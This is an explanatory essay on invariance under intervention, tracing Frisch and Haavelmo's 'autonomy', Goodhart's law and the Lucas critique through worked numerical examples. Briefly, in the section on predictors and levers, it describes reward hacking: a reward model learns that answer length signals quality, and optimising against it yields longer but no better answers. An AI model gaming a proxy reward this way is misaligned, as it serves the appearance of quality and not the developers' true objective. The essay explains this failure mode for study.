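# Invariance under intervention as a test of what can safely be targeted

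## What does it mean for a relationship to hold under intervention?

A relationship between variables is invariant under intervention if it stays the same when somebody acts on the system from outside. The usual example of a relationship without this property is the one between a barometer and the weather. A low reading fairly reliably signals a coming storm, but not once someone moves the needle by hand. The economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo worked on this distinction in the 1930s and 1940s and called the property "autonomy". Philosophers have since built an account of causation on it, and statisticians have devised tests for it.

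The question matters in practice because people who want to change one thing usually have to work through another. The variable they want to change is the *target*. A *proxy* is a variable they measure in its place, and a *lever* is a variable they change in order to change the target. For example, a school system wants its pupils to understand mathematics, measures their test scores, and can alter their teaching hours. Similarly, AI developers cannot observe their true objective directly, so they train on a proxy reward built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. Whether only relationships that survive intervention can safely be targeted depends largely on what "survive" and "intervention" mean.

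### Mechanisms and interventions

A *mechanism* is the process that determines a variable's value, or its distribution, given its direct causes. A *structural equation* represents a mechanism, with the effect on the left and the causes on the right. It should still hold when someone sets the right-hand variables from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting. If someone has pressed the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. The flame determines how well meat on the grill cooks, so with the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the knob at 3, the meat comes out well done.

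Now suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame burns at level 1 regardless of the gas level. To represent this, we replace the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1" and leave every other equation unchanged. Solving the new system gives rare meat. The knob and the gas level both stay at 3, because the flame affects the meat but not the gas.

An *intervention* is a change made from outside to a variable or to the mechanism that sets it. The kerosene is a *surgical* intervention because it replaces exactly one mechanism. A *soft* intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without fixing its value. An example is a half-blocked pipe that halves the gas flow at every knob setting.

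Observing a value is different from setting it. A low flame is evidence of low gas, unless someone made the flame with kerosene, in which case it is not evidence about the gas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* expresses the difference in a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ in cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its probability when an intervention has set $X$ to $x$. The same entry constructs two systems of equations that imply identical correlations among three variables but different results if someone changed one of them. An equation can therefore fit observed data well without being structural.

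### Teaching hours, understanding and test scores

The rest can be done with three variables. Let $H$ be the teaching hours a pupil receives, $U$ the pupil's understanding and $T$ the test score, each expressed as a deviation from its average. The mechanisms are

$$U = H + e, \qquad T = U + u,$$

where $e$ collects everything else that affects understanding and $u$ is luck on the day. $H$, $e$ and $u$ are independent of each other, and each has variance 1. Hours affect understanding, understanding affects the score, and nothing runs the other way. The target is $U$.

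Suppose a researcher manages to measure understanding directly in a sample of pupils, and fits least-squares regressions to predict it.

Regressing $U$ on $H$ gives a slope of 1, which is the structural coefficient. Regressing $U$ on $T$ gives a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of $T$. The variance of $U$ is 1 + 1 = 2, the variance of $T$ is 3, and the covariance is 2, so the slope is 2/3. When a pupil scores a point above average, two thirds of that point is, on average, understanding, and the other third is luck. A researcher who uses both predictors knows $H$ and $T - H$, which equals $e + u$. Since $e$ and $u$ have equal variances, the best guess for $e$ is half of that sum. The estimate of $U$ is then $H + \tfrac{1}{2}(T - H)$, which puts a weight of 1/2 on each variable.

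The school then coaches pupils in exam technique, which adds nothing to their understanding, until every pupil scores 3 points above the old average. In the model, this replaces the equation for $T$ with $T = 3$. The equation for $U$ does not contain $T$, so understanding does not change, whereas the regression slope of 2/3 would have predicted a gain of 2 points. Pupils who scored 3 without coaching do average 2 points of extra understanding, so the regression is a sound guide to which pupils already understand the subject, but it cannot predict the effect of raising their scores.

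A milder form of coaching is harder to spot. If it adds 3 points to each pupil's score without changing their understanding, the slope of understanding on score within the coached class is still 2/3. The intercept is 2 points lower, so an inspector who checked only the slope would miss the change.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It is named after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits to Strathern.

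Steele (1999) insisted in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can break down even when it was not an accident. In the school, scores and understanding were truly connected. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways a regularity can break down. The coaching case is close to the one they call metric manipulation, where somebody sets the measure without changing anything else. Their example is a teacher who alters the grades.

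### Changing the conditions

Coaching acts on the score itself, but the regressions can also shift when only the surrounding conditions change. Suppose schools begin to set their own timetables, so that the variance of $H$ rises to 4. Or suppose the ministry replaces a long exam with a short one, where luck counts for more, and the variance of $u$ rises to 4. The table gives the coefficients for predicting $U$ in each case, with the mean squared error in brackets. The last row covers the case where an experimenter assigns scores at random.

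| Conditions | Slope on $H$ alone | Slope on $T$ alone | Weights on $H$ and $T$ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variances 1 | 1 (error 1) | 2/3 (error 2/3) | 1/2 and 1/2 (error 1/2) |
| Variance of $H$ is 4 | 1 (error 1) | 5/6 (error 5/6) | 1/2 and 1/2 (error 1/2) |
| Variance of $u$ is 4 | 1 (error 1) | 1/3 (error 4/3) | 0.8 and 0.2 (error 0.8) |
| $T$ assigned at random | 1 (error 1) | 0 (error 2) | 1 and 0 (error 1) |

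The slope on hours stays the same throughout, while the slope on the score changes every time, and using an out-of-date value leads to large errors. Someone who keeps multiplying scores by 2/3 after the switch to the short exam has a mean squared error of 2, no better than ignoring the test and guessing that every pupil is average. Even the weights of 1/2 and 1/2, which were the best under the old exam, now do worse (1.25) than hours alone.

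*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same structure in abstract form, with a cause, a target and an effect of the target. Here the variance of the cause and the variance of the target's noise change together, so the weights in the two-variable regression change as well. When both variances are 10, least squares puts 1/11 of the weight on the cause and 10/11 on the effect. The paper then compares predictors by their worst-case error over a class of conditions that includes someone setting the effect to a million. Only the predictor with a weight of 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect keeps its error bounded, since any weight on the effect lets the error grow without limit.

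### Invariant to what?

The weights of the two-variable regression in the table hold when teaching hours become more variable, but not when the exam becomes noisier. So the regression can be called invariant only with respect to specified changes.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, builds this into the definition. Call an *environment* a setting or experimental condition that yields one batch of data. A set of predictors $S$ is invariant over a class of environments $\mathcal{F}$ if the distribution of the target given those predictors,

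$$\mathcal{L}(Y^e \mid X_S^e),$$

is the same for every environment $e$ in $\mathcal{F}$. The direct causes of the target always pass, on two conditions: no environment in the class acts directly on the target, and none alters the mechanism that links the causes to it. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, and it is, since the two conditions amount to holding the target's structural equation fixed.

They are also easy to violate. If parents hire tutors wherever school hours are short, and the tutoring makes up half of each missing hour, then something other than school hours is affecting understanding, and the slope on $H$ falls from 1 to 1/2. If class sizes double and each hour of teaching adds less to understanding, the mechanism itself has changed. The slope of 1 seemed fixed only because neither change happened in the table.

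Definitions also differ in how much has to stay the same. Bühlmann requires the whole distribution of the target given the predictors to stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues let the noise in the target vary and require, in effect, only that the target's expected value given the predictors stay the same. The weaker requirement is enough for an official who cares about average understanding, but probably not for one who must guarantee a minimum for every pupil.

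Someone about to act needs a relationship to hold under the interventions they are going to make, and these are generally a wider class than the interventions they have data on. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) finds that, in linear models, the benefits of invariance-based methods shrink strongly when new conditions include kinds of change that were absent from the training data.

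### Good predictors and levers

In the original conditions, the test score predicts understanding better than teaching hours do, with an error of 2/3 against 1, but changing the score has no effect on understanding. In this model, only changing the hours does. Hours can be made an arbitrarily poor predictor without altering their effect. If the variance of $e$ is raised to 100, hours account for about 1% of the variation in understanding, yet an extra hour still adds exactly one point.

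Least squares gives weight to any variable that helps predict the target. The target's effects, and variables that merely share a cause with it, often predict it better than its causes do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case from AI training, in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. A *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to score answers, may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training another system to raise that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

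A relationship can stay the same across all the conditions an analyst has seen and still mislead about what an intervention will do. An analyst who had data only from before and after the timetable reform would find the weights of 1/2 and 1/2 perfectly stable, and might conclude that each extra point on the test brings half a point of understanding, when in fact it brings none. Data in which something has disturbed the score independently of understanding, such as the noisier exam or the random assignment, would expose the mistake. A *robust* lever is one whose effect stays the same under the interventions one will actually make, and stability under other changes is weak evidence of that. For the same reason, inferring invariance from causes, a step Bühlmann traces to Haavelmo in 1943, is much easier than inferring causes from invariance. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters,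 Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) attempts the harder inference with a method called invariant causal prediction.

### The claim in two halves

The rule that only invariant relationships can safely be targeted, as usually stated, combines two claims that could fail separately. The first is that invariance is *necessary*, meaning that acting on one variable is a safe way to change another only if the relationship between them stays the same under the interventions one will make. The second is that invariance is *sufficient*, meaning that stability under those interventions is enough to make acting on the relationship safe.

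"Safe" must mean that the person who acts gets roughly the change in the target that they wanted, without damage elsewhere that outweighs it. If it meant only that the relationship continues to hold, both halves of the claim would be true by definition and not worth examining.

The coaching example suggests that invariance is necessary, since the school relied on a relationship that its own action broke and gained nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI objectives, that a proxy needs validation "under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide", but adds that optimising a proxy does not always make it harmful. That reservation gives some reason to doubt that invariance is necessary. If longer school days tire the pupils and the return on an extra hour drops from 1 to 0.8, the relationship has changed, but the pupils still learn more than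 before.

Invariance under intervention may not be enough to make a target safe. The slope of understanding on hours may stay at exactly 1 however many hours the school adds, even if pupils lose sleep to fit them in.

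## What did Frisch and Haavelmo mean by an autonomous relation?

In July 1938 a group of economists met in Cambridge to discuss a study that Jan Tinbergen had made for the League of Nations. Tinbergen had fitted equations to business-cycle statistics, and in one of his volumes he claimed to offer a statistical test of business-cycle theories. For the meeting, Ragnar Frisch wrote a hurried memorandum, which Hendry and Morgan (1995) printed with Tinbergen's reply as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch thought Tinbergen's work might be the most important step forward in its field for years, but he denied that it tested any theory. He complained that Tinbergen more or less took it for granted that equations fitted to data are the same kind of thing as the equations of a theory.

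*Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, 2011) describes a 1934 book in which Frisch considered three variables that obey two linear relations at once. Each relation confines the observations to a plane, so they all fall on the line where the two planes meet. Any number of other planes pass through the same line. If the true relations are $x = y + z$ and $z = 2y$, for example, then $x = 3y$, $x = 1.5z$ and $x = 5y - z$ fit the data equally well. If the measurements contain small errors, a regression of $x$ on $y$ and $z$ returns one definite answer, but the errors determine which one. Frisch called this "fictitious determinateness".

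Trygve Haavelmo, who had been Frisch's assistant, took the argument further in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He credits the 1938 memorandum with the term "autonomy" and with many of the ideas in his own discussion of it. He calls a relation *confluent* if it comes from combining two or more relations of a system. Here $x = 3y$ is confluent because it combines $x = y + z$ with $z = 2y$. If someone intervenes on $z$ so that it no longer equals $2y$, $x = 3y$ fails, but $x = y + z$ may well still hold. Data from before the intervention cannot distinguish $x = 3y$ from $x = y + z$.

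### The car and the class of possible structures

Haavelmo starts from a puzzle in applied work. Economists usually have theoretical reasons to think that many factors matter, but they find that a few are enough to fit the data, and then the simple relation fails on new data. Part of his explanation is a distinction between *potential* and *factual* influence. A factor has potential influence on a variable if changing it would change the variable. It has factual influence in a dataset only if it varied there. An economist who drops every factor without factual influence may therefore lose the one that would have explained the next failure.

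The other part concerns how people build theories. They consider one relation at a time and ask what would follow if its causes took certain values, without asking whether those values can occur together. The other relations rule out most combinations, and the data contain only those that remain, which may be very few. In the extreme case of an economy at rest in equilibrium, every quantity is constant, and a list of constants would describe the data perfectly.

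Haavelmo used a car to show what such a description lacks. A driver on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's maximum speed. This relation may be all the driver needs to hold a given speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. It has low autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at once. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are highly autonomous with respect to the car because they describe how some of its parts work regardless of what happens in the others.

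He then defines autonomy using a class $\Omega$ of structures, meaning complete systems of relations, wide enough that at least one of them would roughly describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. Let $\omega_A$ be the subclass of structures in which a relation $A$ holds. $A$ is autonomous with respect to $\omega_A$, and its *degree* of autonomy is greater the larger $\omega_A$ is compared with $\Omega$.

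"Larger" needs a measure, which Haavelmo requires only to be nonnegative, positive for $\Omega$, and never smaller for a class than for a class it contains. He suggests it might stand for "importance" or "credibility" as well as size. So two engineers who disagree about which parts of a car are likely to wear out could agree on all the physics and still rank the same relations differently. The definition makes clear what a claim of autonomy is about, but it doesn't give a standard value for how autonomous a relation is.

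### Replacing one equation

The formal core of the argument compares two ways of writing the same system. The original system, Haavelmo's (8.1), is a set of $m$ equations in $n$ variables,

$$f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m,$$

where the last $n - m$ variables are given from outside. Solving it gives (8.2), in which each of the first $m$ variables is a function of the outside variables alone. Economists now call this the reduced form. As long as nothing changes, the two systems describe the movements of the variables equally well.

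A small market shows what happens when something does change. (The numbers are invented.) Let $q$ be the quantity sold, $p$ the price, $m$ buyers' income measured from some base level, and $\tau$ a tax on each unit:

$$q = 10 - p + m \quad \text{(demand)}, \qquad q = p - \tau \quad \text{(supply)}.$$

Income and the tax come from outside. The solved form is

$$p = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau, \qquad q = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}m - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau.$$

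Now suppose sellers become twice as responsive, so that supply is $q = 2(p - \tau)$. The demand equation still holds because buyers behave as before. But the solved equation for quantity becomes $q = \tfrac{20}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}m - \tfrac{2}{3}\tau$, and every coefficient in the price equation changes as well. An analyst who had recorded only the solved equations would see every coefficient change, with no sign that only one of the original equations had changed.

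The solved form does allow income and the tax to move freely. Haavelmo's relation (8.4) is weaker still. Suppose the outside variables have been following fixed paths over time. Then it may be possible to write one inside variable as a function of a single outside variable, $x_1 = F(x_n)$, and the fit may be excellent. In the market, let the government raise the tax as incomes grow, so that $m = 2\tau$ year after year. The data will then satisfy

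$$q = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau$$

exactly, and sales will seem to rise with the tax. A minister who trusted this and raised the tax by 2, with income unchanged, would expect sales to go up by 1. They would go down by 1.

| Relation | Tax and income keep to their old path | Tax changes alone | Sellers become more responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equation | holds | holds | holds |
| Original supply equation | holds | holds | fails |
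| Solved equation for $q$ | holds | holds | fails |
| $q = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau$ | holds | fails | fails |

### A demand curve that fits and fails

Haavelmo's own example of the same trap concerns the estimation of demand from historical data, which was a large part of what econometricians did at the time. People with equal money income $R$ buy an amount $x$ of some good, whose price is $p$, while the general cost of living is $P$. He assumes that the true demand function, (8.5), is

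$$x = a\,\frac{p}{P} + b\,\frac{R}{P} + c + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small random term. Buyers respond to the price relative to other prices, and to what their income will buy. By assumption this holds for any values of $p/P$ and $R/P$ that anyone might impose.

If the variables stay close to their averages $p_0$, $R_0$ and $P_0$, a linear equation is a good approximation:

$$x \approx \frac{a}{P_0}\,p + \frac{b}{P_0}\,R - \frac{a p_0 + b R_0}{P_0^2}\,P + \text{constant}.$$

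The linear version drops the terms in which two deviations are multiplied together. In the true function, the effect of a one-krone price increase on demand is $a/P$, so it halves when the cost of living doubles. The linear version keeps this effect fixed at $a/P_0$, which makes only a trivial difference when movements are small.

The more serious trouble is that another equation of exactly the same linear form can fit the data for an unrelated reason. Haavelmo supposes that prices and incomes happen to have moved over time in such a way that

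$$\frac{p}{P} = k_1 p + k_2 P + k_0, \qquad \frac{R}{P} = m_1 R + m_2 P + m_0,$$

which, he notes, a wide class of simple time paths will satisfy. Substituting these into the demand function gives a linear equation in $p$, $R$ and $P$ with coefficients $ak_1$, $bm_1$ and $ak_2 + bm_2$. It may fit better than the proper approximation does, because within these data it involves no approximation at all. But it's a confluent relation. It mixes buyers' behaviour with the accident of how prices and incomes moved.

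The coefficients can be badly wrong. Leave income and the random term out, and let demand be $x = 20 - 10\,p/P$. Suppose that over three years the cost of living is 1, 1.1 and 1.2, while the price of the good is 1, 1.21 and 1.44, always the square of the cost of living. Then $p/P$ equals $P$, and purchases are 10, 9 and 8. Regressing purchases on both price variables gives a perfect fit:

$$x = 20 - 10P,$$

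with a coefficient of zero on the good's own price. An analyst would conclude that buyers ignore the price, and that a higher cost of living makes them buy less. Both conclusions are false. If the shop cut the price from 1.44 to 1.2 in the third year, the fitted equation would predict no change, but purchases would rise from 8 to 10.

Haavelmo therefore warns against abandoning a form of a relation that has strong theoretical support just because another form fits one particular set of data better. This advice is sound, but it depends heavily on the theory being right.

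### When the policy itself creates the pattern

In these examples the misleading pattern comes from outside variables that happen to move together. Haavelmo's last case, a simplified version of Knut Wicksell's theory of interest rates and prices, has a policymaker producing it. If banks set their interest rate below the "normal" rate, at which saving equals investment, firms borrow more than people save, and prices rise. Write $\rho$ for the banks' rate, $\bar\rho$ for the normal rate, $I - S$ for the excess of investment over saving, and dots for rates of change. Then, with $g$ and $k$ positive,

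$$I - S = -g(\rho - \bar\rho), \qquad \dot P = k(I - S).$$

Now suppose that for some years the banks protect their reserves by raising their rate whenever investment exceeds saving and lowering it in the opposite case, so that $\dot\rho = c(I - S)$, with $c$ positive. Combining this with the price equation gives

$$\dot P = \frac{k}{c}\,\dot\rho.$$

In those years prices and interest rates rise and fall together. Someone who took this for a law might cut interest rates to lower prices, but according to the theory the cut would raise them. The relation holds only while the banks keep to their rule, so it can't be used to judge a different rule. Robert Lucas made this problem famous in his 1976 critique of policy evaluation.

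Haavelmo's claim that a confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations it was derived from is too strong. Combining the two Wicksellian equations gives $\dot P = -kg(\rho - \bar\rho)$, which depends on $k$ and $g$ only through their product. If $k$ doubled and $g$ halved, both original equations would fail, but the combined one would still hold. The claim is right when the original relations change one at a time, but not when their changes tend to cancel out.

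### Autonomy and persistence

Haavelmo distinguishes a relation's autonomy from its persistence. Autonomy depends on which hypothetical changes the relation would survive if they occurred, while persistence depends on the changes that did occur, so a relation that has lasted is not necessarily autonomous. The pattern of rising prices and rising interest rates could persist for fifty years if the banks never changed their rule, without becoming any more autonomous. An equation could also survive nearly every conceivable change and still break down often, because the few changes that upset it are common.

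Autonomy and persistence coincide only if economists succeed in building relations that are autonomous with respect to the changes most likely to happen. Juselius (2012), in *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR*, points out that fast computers now make it easy to test whether coefficients stayed constant over a sample, which would probably have taken too long in Haavelmo's day. But even with longer data, such a test measures only persistence and can't show whether a relation would hold under a policy nobody has tried.

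Haavelmo admits two difficulties in recognising an autonomous relation. The first is that autonomy is highly relative, because any system of relations might follow from a more basic one that would survive more changes. The laws of friction, for example, are autonomous with respect to the car, but physicists can ask what those laws depend on. The second is that no formal method will pick out the autonomous relations, since two equations can have exactly the same form and fit the same data even if only one is autonomous. Haavelmo calls choosing between them "an art" that takes intuition and factual knowledge.

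A rule that only autonomous relations are safe to act on is of limited use if people must already know a good deal about how the system works to identify them. The examples still offer some guidance. In each of them, one can ask what kept the pattern stable and whether the planned action would disturb it.

### What the Cowles economists kept

Haavelmo's ideas reached most economists through the Cowles Commission, the American research group that worked out how to estimate systems of simultaneous equations in the 1940s and early 1950s. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, finds that Haavelmo's main legacy there was his analysis of simultaneous equations. The group concentrated on identification, the question of whether data and theoretical assumptions together can determine a system's coefficients. Autonomy is a different question, because economists can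 determine a coefficient exactly without knowing whether it will stay the same after a reform.

Some members of the group did develop the idea. In the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a speaker compares Frisch's sense of autonomy with that of Tjalling Koopmans, a leading figure at Cowles. For Frisch, a feature of the economy such as a parameter is autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. For Koopmans, a relation is autonomous if one can take it out of one model and put it in another. The market's demand equation could go into a model with a monopoly seller, whereas the solved equation for quantity would be useless there. A relation can be autonomous in Frisch's sense but not in Koopmans's. For example, the demand equation for coffee in Norway might stay the same under any Norwegian tax reform and still not apply to Italy.

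In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Jacob Marschak argued that how much of a structure a decision-maker has to know depends on the decision. His example was a monopolist choosing how much to produce under a tax. Past experience of output and profit is enough while the tax stays the same, but the firm needs to know more if the tax is about to change. In the invented market, too, the knowledge needed depends on the decision. A minister who will change only the tax can use the solved equation for $q$ without knowing the separate slopes of demand and supply. If state shops are going to sell any amount at a price of 4, the demand equation alone predicts sales of $6 + m$.

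This example qualifies the claim that only invariant relationships are safe to target. The solved equation is confluent and would no longer hold if sellers changed their behaviour, but a minister who changes only the tax can still rely on the effect of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. A safe action therefore does not require high autonomy in Haavelmo's sense. The relation only has to hold under the action and any other changes likely to happen meanwhile, which may be few.

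Leonid Hurwicz built this into the definition of structure in *On the Structural Form of Interdependent Systems* (1962), where a system of equations is structural only relative to a specified set of modifications. Two economists with different modifications in mind can therefore disagree about which equations are structural without either being mistaken. The solved form of the market is structural for someone who will change only income and the tax, but not for someone who expects sellers to change. Hurwicz replaces Haavelmo's unspecified measure with an explicit list of changes, much as Bühlmann defines invariance over a specified class of environments.

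### How the word faded

Some economists used the word at first. In 1948 the economics institute in Oslo compiled a 60-page memorandum, "Autonomy of economic relations", which, according to the University of Oslo's *memoranda and others*, reproduced pieces by Frisch, Haavelmo, Koopmans and Tinbergen. According to Hoover, economists largely neglected the topic after Marschak's paper until Lucas revived it in 1976. Lucas credited Marschak and did not mention Haavelmo.

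Textbooks probably contributed to the disappearance of the term "autonomy". Hoover checked the 46 econometrics textbooks on his own shelves, admittedly a sample of convenience, and found that 20 never cite Haavelmo. Those that cite his 1944 monograph do so mainly for simultaneous equations. Jack Johnston's *Econometric Methods* cites him in its 1963 edition and drops him from the next two, with little change in the substance. Hoover didn't count uses of the word "autonomy", so his evidence is indirect, but it fits a history in which the estimation methods became common knowledge and the question behind them got less attention. Part of the disappearance is only a change of name. John Aldrich, whose 1989 history Juselius quotes, puts autonomy at the centre of Frisch's concepts and remarks that people now more often call it "structural invariance".

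Modern readers disagree about Haavelmo's legacy. Hoover quotes James Heckman, an econometrician who was long a critic, as objecting that Haavelmo and Cowles specified their models before looking at the data, which leaves no room for learning from it. Hoover replies that Haavelmo explicitly allowed the data to suggest new hypotheses, and Haavelmo's text seems to support this. Heckman's complaint still has some force against autonomy in particular, because Haavelmo gives no procedure for discovering it.

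By 2015 the argument had moved to causation. Judea Pearl, in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, presents Haavelmo as the first to see how economic models can guide policy, and his own methods, including the *do* notation, as the mature form of that insight. He thinks most economists are unaware of what they inherited. Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto, in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, also credit Haavelmo with the first rigorous treatment of causality. But they think that treatment lies in his use of hypothetical models, where one input varies while the others stay fixed, and they consider Pearl's calculus a needlessly complicated substitute. They also object that its graphs, which contain no loops, cannot in general represent variables that determine each other, such as price and quantity.

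The market example partly supports that objection. Suppose the government fixes the price at 4, with $m$ and $\tau$ both zero. Buyers want 6 units and sellers offer 4. If the state makes up the shortage, the demand equation gives the quantity sold, and the supply equation no longer matters. If it doesn't, the supply equation gives the quantity and some buyers go without. A surgical intervention on the price has to replace one of the two equations, but Haavelmo's system (8.1) doesn't determine which, because he doesn't assign variables to equations. Pearl's structural equations assign one variable to each equation by putting it on the left. Herbert Simon, in his work on causal ordering, had tried to derive the assignment from the pattern of the equations.

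## Does a change of policy alter the relationships it relies on?

In Haavelmo's interest-rate example, a change in the banks' rule would break the link between interest rates and prices but leave the equations for borrowers, savers and prices unchanged. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such equations would change too, an argument known as the Lucas critique. People plan ahead, and their plans depend on what they expect the authorities to do. If people know that the authorities have adopted a new rule, they will behave differently in circumstances that otherwise look the same.

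Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments. Economists estimated a model's coefficients from past data, fed in different future paths for taxes or the money supply, and compared the results. The comparison makes sense only if the coefficients stay the same whichever path the government chooses. Lucas argued that a reform would change the coefficients, so even accurate estimates from before it would be wrong afterwards. He did not deny that the models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, which works while policy stays much the same but gives no reason to trust the equations about an untried policy.

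### A subsidy for apprentices

An invented example shows how a coefficient can depend on policy. A government subsidises apprentices, and $x_t$ is the amount by which the subsidy in year $t$ exceeds its long-run average. The subsidy follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + \text{noise},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of this year's difference that carries over into the next. Firms have to hire a year ahead, so their extra hiring $y_t$ depends on the subsidy they expect next year:

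$$y_t = b\,E_t[x_{t+1}] = b\lambda x_t.$$

Let $b = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. An economist who regresses hiring on the current subsidy finds a slope of 1.8 in every new batch of data. Then a new government decides that subsidies should return quickly to their average, and $\lambda$ falls to 0.2. Firms are as keen on subsidised apprentices as before, but a high subsidy this year is now a poor guide to next year's, so the slope drops to 0.4. If the government raises the subsidy by one unit, hiring rises by 0.4 units instead of the 1.8 that the old equation predicts.

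Only $b$ is the same under both rules. The economist could recover it by dividing 1.8 by 0.9, but would have to know that firms respond to the subsidy they expect. If firms instead hired 1.8 apprentices for each unit of the current subsidy out of habit, without thinking about the future, the old data would look identical, but the slope would stay at 1.8 after the reform. If firms were slow to notice the new rule, the slope would fall gradually over some years.

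Lucas therefore thought economists had some hope of predicting how people would respond to a new policy only if the government adopted a rule that people understood. If a government changes course without explaining itself, nobody can tell what people will come to expect, so nobody can forecast their response. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

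### Consumption, investment and inflation

Lucas worked through three parts of the standard models. For consumption, he used the theory that people spend a fixed fraction of their *permanent* income, meaning the steady income worth as much as the stream they expect to receive. John Muth had shown that when people cannot tell lasting changes in income from passing ones, their best forecast is a weighted average of past incomes, with smaller weights on earlier years. A regression of spending on present and past income will then fit well, but its weights depend on how income has been behaving, which a government can change.

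Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income. People who understand it raise their spending at once by the full amount the theory implies. The regression treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might not last. Assume, with invented numbers, that people discount the future by 5% a year and that the regression gives each past year's income 0.6 times the weight of the following year's. The regression then predicts 43% of the true response in the first year, 66% in the second and 79% in the third, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If the supplement instead grows by 3% a year for ever, the prediction settles at about 41% of the true response.

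In the investment case, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, assuming that firms expect any tax change to be permanent. Lucas pointed out that governments fight recessions by making such a credit temporary, so that firms buy equipment sooner.

Lucas's figures are 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for wear. At these rates, a firm that buys a machine for 1 spends 1.14 including a year's interest and ends the year with a machine worth 0.85, so holding the machine for the year costs 0.29. A permanent credit of 10% (an illustrative figure) lowers the price of machines both this year and next, which reduces that cost by a tenth. A credit that will be gone next year cuts the cost much further, to $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.85 = 0.176$, because the firm pays only 0.9 now and still has a machine worth 0.85 at the end. Firms that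 expect a credit also delay buying, because machines they buy today will lose value when it arrives.

| What firms expect of the credit | Yearly cost with credit off | Yearly cost with credit on | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, permanent once offered | 0.290 | 0.261 | 0.029 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.307 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| On and off in alternate years | 0.375 | 0.176 | 0.199 |

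In Lucas's model, the extra capital that firms want is proportional to this fall in cost. The effect in the middle row is about 4.5 times what the assumption of permanence implies, and in the last row about 7 times. These figures are rough, and Lucas thought the 4.5 would probably come down somewhat if firms took realistic amounts of time to adjust. The relationship changes with the policy here, so a minister who relied on the old estimate would get more investment than expected. That error is in the government's favour and not obviously serious.

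The third case was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls the belief that governments could exploit it a classic example of the fallacy. In Lucas's model, sellers know the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price goes up, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has risen or all prices are rising, so they respond as if it were partly the former. Output then departs from its trend by

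$$\theta\gamma\,(P - P^e), \qquad \theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $P$ is the general price level and $P^e$ the level people expected, both in logarithms. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how strongly sellers respond to a relative price, $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general level around what people expected.

Let $\gamma = 1$ and let the two variances be equal, so that $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$. If inflation averages 2% and people expect 2%, a year of 4% inflation raises output 1% above its trend. Years of such data will show a stable trade-off. But if the government holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, and output returns to its trend. The slope is still $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and only the intercept has moved, as with the milder exam coaching. If the policy also makes inflation more erratic, the slope falls too.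 With $\sigma^2$ three times $\tau^2$, $\theta$ falls to $\tfrac{1}{4}$, because sellers learn that a price rise is probably general and respond to it less.

### Testing for breaks

Lucas summed up his argument as a syllogism. Econometric models consist of people's best decision rules, and those rules vary with the processes people have to forecast, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". The syllogism does not show how large the alteration will be. If $\lambda$ in the apprentice example goes from 0.9 to 0.85, the slope goes from 1.8 to 1.7, and a minister could keep using the old equation without much harm. Whether real policy changes are more like this or more like the drop to 0.2 is an empirical question.

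Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard had introduced the main concept for testing it in 1983. A variable $x$ is *super exogenous* for the coefficients of an equation explaining $y$ if economists can estimate the coefficients from the behaviour of $y$ given $x$, without modelling $x$ as well, and if the coefficients stay the same when the process generating $x$ changes. In the example, the current subsidy is not super exogenous for the slope of hiring on the subsidy, because the slope contains $\lambda$. The subsidy would be super exogenous if firms hired from habit.

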